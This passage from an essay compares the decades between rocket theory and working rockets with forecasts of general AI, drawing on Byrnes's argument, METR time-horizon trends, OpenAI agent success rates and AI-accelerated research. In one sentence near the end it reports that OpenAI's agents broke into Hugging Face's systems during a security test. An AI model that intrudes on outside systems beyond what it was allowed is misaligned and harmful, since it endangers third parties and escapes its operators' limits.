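The rocket equation is exact and general, and it contains quantities that a builder can buy. In 1936, Dornberger's group could therefore start from a distance on a map and calculate the mass ratio their rocket needed. AIXI shares the first property and scaling laws share the second, but nothing in AI connects a goal to a design requirement in this way.

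### Is a basic idea still missing?

The rocket comparison works best if AI is now where rocketry was after 1903, when the principle was settled but the parts still had to be made. Byrnes thinks AI has not reached that stage, because he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found and that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, do not have.

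His main evidence is the human brain. The cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated about 100 million times, and its design has to be simple enough to fit in a small genome. It changed little between chimpanzees and people, yet people invented farming, science and rockets. Language models, in his view, rely on huge amounts of computing and years of work adapting them to one task after another, while a person can simply learn a new trade. He expects AGI in perhaps 5 to 25 years, running on something like one gaming graphics card.

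If Byrnes is right, general AI would reverse the order of events in the rocket case, where the rocket equation came first and thousands of people then spent years on the engineering. He expects the idea to come last, and guesses that it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of work to get from the first impressive results to an AI that surpasses people in almost everything. The 300 people who moved to Peenemünde in 1937 would have done 30 person-years of work in about five weeks. He can defend such a small number because a learning machine acquires most of its abilities by itself, whereas people had to design every valve of the A-4.

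Byrnes argues that the idea could still be undiscovered even though companies are spending billions on AI. He concedes that highly profitable breakthroughs are rarely overlooked, but cites wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as examples that were. He adds that no one had settled the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize.

That last example is out of date. In November 2026 thezvi reported that Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, and Levent Alpoge had proved the hypothesis, and that Anthropic had since cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof stands, a language model contributed to the sort of discovery that Byrnes expected people to make, with AI as one more research tool. That does not refute him, because a computer can check a proof line by line, which is not possible for a new theory of intelligence.

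*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* reaches a similar conclusion with later dates, putting the middle of its estimate at around 2075. Its author responds to the researcher Carl Shulman, who notes that the computing used for AI has been growing four times as fast as it did for most of the field's history. Shulman argues that the field is therefore passing quickly through the amounts of computing that AGI might need, so AGI is unusually likely to arrive in any given year of this period. The author replies that this holds only if every necessary input is growing, and that the supply of original thinking about intelligence has grown much less. Insights that build on one another also have to come in sequence, so adding people barely speeds them up.

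The same essay criticises the belief that AGI will follow once nothing obvious stands in the way, since bridges do not hold weight "just because there's nothing blocking them from holding weight". Having one working version of an idea is also not enough. A program that learns chess by playing against itself uses a far narrower kind of self-play than children or evolution do. The rocket engineers knew this difficulty well. The A-2 of 1934 had a gyroscope, but its heavy flywheel did nothing to solve the A-4's steering problem.

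People on the other side usually extrapolate trends and rarely argue outright that AI needs no more basic ideas. Byrnes complains that many researchers admit a new approach is possible if asked, then answer every other question as if there won't be one. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, extrapolated one such trend to a median estimate of three years until AGI, though it also forecast that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027.

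The best evidence for their side comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published a report on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed around 80 per cent of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. They saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said they had changed their view of the obstacles several times and had little confidence in this conclusion.

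The report alarmed people who had already expected AGI soon. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Neither he nor METR claims to know that the present approach contains every idea it needs. METR measured speed on well-defined tasks, and those measurements would not reveal a missing idea until progress stopped.

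New ideas still come mostly from people. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), relays what OpenAI's researchers said about two of its latest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who worked on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some who worked on the first stage had developed solutions together with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. So engineering on the present approach depends on new ideas, perhaps comparable to Thiel's cups and Hoelzer's capacitors. Nobody can tell yet whether it also needs an idea as big as the rocket equation.

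### How long a task AI can finish

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR forecast from this trend that within a decade AI agents would complete many software tasks that take people days or weeks, even if its measurements were wrong by a factor of 10. By January 2026, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days (METR, 2026).

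Allowing for a large error in the time horizons changes a forecast by less time than it might seem, because the horizons grow by doubling. A factor of 10 is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at the old rate and 10 at the new one. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data and found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

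A steady trend can still mislead if its units change along the way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take them 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

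Rocketry offers a test of this sort of forecast. The A-1's engine of 1933 produced 300 kilograms of thrust and the A-3's engine of 1937 produced 1,500, so thrust had doubled about every 21 months. Someone who extended that trend in 1937 would have expected a 25-tonne engine in 1944. An engine of that size flew in 1942, after the Army had greatly increased its spending. An error of two years is respectable for a seven-year forecast, but nobody could have predicted from the thrust trend that the rocket's skin would burst during descent.

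METR has begun to look for AI's equivalent of the rocket's skin. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) extended its tests to longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that progress stayed exponential on tasks that a computer can mark, but that models were weaker where the work needed judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models on coding and mathematics by automatically rewarding correct answers, which is hard to do for choosing a research direction.

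OpenAI has published figures from its own laboratory. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents finished research tasks without help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

These numbers allow a rough comparison with the A-4, whose small risks multiplied because every part had to work. If an agent's chance of failure were the same in every hour and no failure could be repaired, a six-hour task would be like two three-hour tasks in a row, with a success rate of 0.46 × 0.46, or 21 per cent. The actual rate was 35 per cent. For March, the same calculation gives 5 per cent, but the actual rate was 13 per cent. The agents therefore did better on long tasks than a chain of unrepairable parts would. They may be catching some of their own mistakes, which a relay in a falling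 rocket could not do. Researchers may also have handed over long tasks only when those tasks looked easy.

Agents succeeded on 79 per cent of requests to monitor a training run, 35 per cent of requests to launch one, and 25 per cent of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly complete work could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

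AI agents can handle only much shorter tasks when they must succeed more often. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam calculated the length of task at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real work inside AI companies. He got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for badly specified requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave lengths 41 and 33 times as long. At OpenAI, the length was some three hours when agents had to succeed on only about half of tasks.

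Some of the gap is a matter of definition, because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. A 33-fold gap is also only about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. But if Naam is right that the 80 per cent horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted, the gap is widening. His finding covers only five months, and OpenAI changed its method between its two reports. It still matters more than the size of the gap, because a different growth rate would change the predicted date by years.

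### What each explanation of the delay would mean for AI

Tsiolkovskiy's idea needed a sponsor, industry, the exchange of results and solutions to a series of technical problems before it could lead to working long-range rockets. Each of these would mean something different for AI.

If a lack of money delayed the rocket, AI has already passed that stage. Goddard's grants totaled roughly $4.5 million in today's money. In October 2026, an OpenAI researcher in the top tenth of users was using $23,000 worth of coding agents a day at list prices. At that rate, the researcher would use the equivalent of all Goddard's grants in about 200 days. A forecaster who takes this view has no reason to add any of the 29 years before the German Army began funding rockets to an AI forecast. Only the engineering time is left, and AI companies are already some way into it.

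It matters, though, whether more spending still speeds up progress. METR is confident that faster growth in computing did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. If they are right, progress will slow when spending can no longer grow so fast. At Peenemünde, more steel and workers would already have saved little time in 1940.

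By 1932 most of the A-4's materials had been on sale for more than a decade. If AI is similar, the world may already have enough chips for AGI, and the date depends on when somebody learns how to use them. Byrnes's view that AGI could run on a single gaming card is the extreme case. A forecaster who agrees with him should expect little warning, because charts of chip production or model size would not show that the missing idea was close. Someone who thinks AGI needs far more computing than exists today can track the growth of data centres instead.

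The Germans had to rediscover what Goddard kept to himself, which probably delayed them by a year or two at most. AI companies also keep secrets, but outsiders lose more as a result. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks, which forecasters need most. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who found that the report "is missing too much".

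Outsiders can easily misread a gap in published research, as Dornberger did when he took Goddard's silence for a sign of secret military work. A redacted page may hide a breakthrough or only an ordinary commercial secret.

The A-4 could fly its full course long before it could do so reliably. If AI follows this pattern, systems that can sometimes do a researcher's job will appear well before systems that people can trust to do it unsupervised. The weak results on judgment, and the quarter of an hour at 80 per cent success, fit that expectation.

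AI developers can probably close the gap between theory and a working system faster than Peenemünde did. Each A-4 test used up a rocket, and the early ones sent back no radio measurements. AI researchers can run several attempts at once, and a failed attempt leaves a complete record. iXBT reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. Some trials still cause harm, however. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. OpenAI staff's work on safety grew by 77 per cent between January and September, and it grew faster after the incident. As agents do more in the outside world, testing them will put more outsiders at risk, as firing rockets over Poland did.

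Unlike rockets, AI can also speed up its own development. OpenAI's researchers now test experimental tools in one day instead of several. If METR is right about Anthropic, progress that used to take ten years would take five at the present speed, and less if the speed keeps rising. The rocket case can't help forecasters with this, because better engines did not help Thiel's group design the next one faster.

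The lag between rocket theory and working rockets can't reliably date general AI, because the answer depends on which starting point and which lag the forecaster picks. Adding the 39 years between Tsiolkovskiy's equation and the first long flight to 2005, when Hutter's book on AIXI appeared, gives 2044. Adding the ten years that the German Army needed to 2020, the year of the scaling laws, gives 2030. Byrnes would object to both dates, since he thinks nobody has yet written the paper to count from.
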